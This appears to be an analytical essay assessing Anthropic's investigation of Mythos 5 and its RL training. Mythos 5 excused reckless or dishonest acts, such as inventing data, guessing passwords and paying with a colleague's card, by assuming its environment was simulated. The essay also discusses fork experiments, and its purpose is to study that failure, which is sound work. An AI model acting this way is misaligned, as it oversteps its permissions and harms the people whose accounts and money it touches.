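Anthropic therefore searched for episodes in which a model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts because its environment was simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks where the model operated a website or application. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model then tried things like inventing data, guessing passwords or paying with a colleague's card.

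A run of a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases. The important test is whether these cases earned higher rewards than other attempts at the same tasks, as OpenAI checked for goblins. A falling rate does not rule this out, because other environments may discourage the behaviour more strongly than a faulty one rewards it.

In the related computer and website tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in RL to 0.14% late. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an anomaly for how often it used this excuse, but the comparison relies heavily on the early figure, while the figures for other models come from late in training. At that stage Opus 5 had a higher rate (0.21%) than Mythos 5, though it was one of the two best models on the test of biased reasoning. Early figures for the other models would show whether Mythos 5 was unusual.

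Anthropic offers another explanation that does not require a reward for misconduct. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. RL might strengthen that assumption even in episodes where the model behaves well, and a classifier for bad conduct would miss those episodes. A better test would give every checkpoint the same ambiguous evidence and record how often each one concludes that the setting is simulated.

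### The fork and the missing starting point

The clearest causal evidence comes from the fork. Anthropic copied a Mythos 5 checkpoint from midway through RL and trained the copy with more alignment environments, which teach a model to respect boundaries. In one such environment, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

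The ordinary second half of RL lowered the average score from 5.2 at the fork point to 4.1 in the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. In the copy trained with more alignment environments, the score fell to 2.8. Of Anthropic's experiments on this failure, this one comes closest to changing only one part of the training, and it is good evidence that more alignment training would have helped.

How much it would have helped is less certain. Anthropic reports using 12 seeds, but these appear to be starting points for the test scenarios, since each arm is a single trained model. The comparison does not measure how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. If the copy also trained for longer, some of the improvement could come from the extra steps.

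The fork identifies a remedy but not the failure's origin, because the score was already 5.2 when the two copies separated. Anthropic gives no score for Mythos 5 from before RL, and the verdict depends on what that score was. If the starting checkpoint scored about 2, the first half of RL made the reasoning much worse and the second half only partly repaired it. If it scored about 5, the failure was inherited and RL reduced it slightly. If it scored 8, RL reduced the failure throughout.

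The falling scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cannot fill this gap, because those models trained on different mixtures of environments. They were also first measured early in RL rather than before it, with scores of 4.4 for Opus 5 and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1. Much of the difference between them therefore arose before RL or in its first steps, and measuring their starting checkpoints would show which.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One was trained with early alignment environments. The other left them out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

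Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Comparing the two forked versions makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because they also differed in the penalty. The penalty might have contributed too, since a model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to check whether it has permission. Training two more versions, one with both the environments and the penalty and one with neither, would separate the effects.

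Anthropic's verdict that it found no definitive root cause is well supported. Its suggestion that RL did not encourage the behaviour goes beyond the evidence, because the first half of Mythos 5's RL run is unaccounted for. If Anthropic still has the starting checkpoint, it could run the same 12 scenarios on it. That checkpoint may be too weak to reach the point where Mythos 5 began making excuses, so the researchers should also have it continue Mythos 5's transcripts from just before that point.
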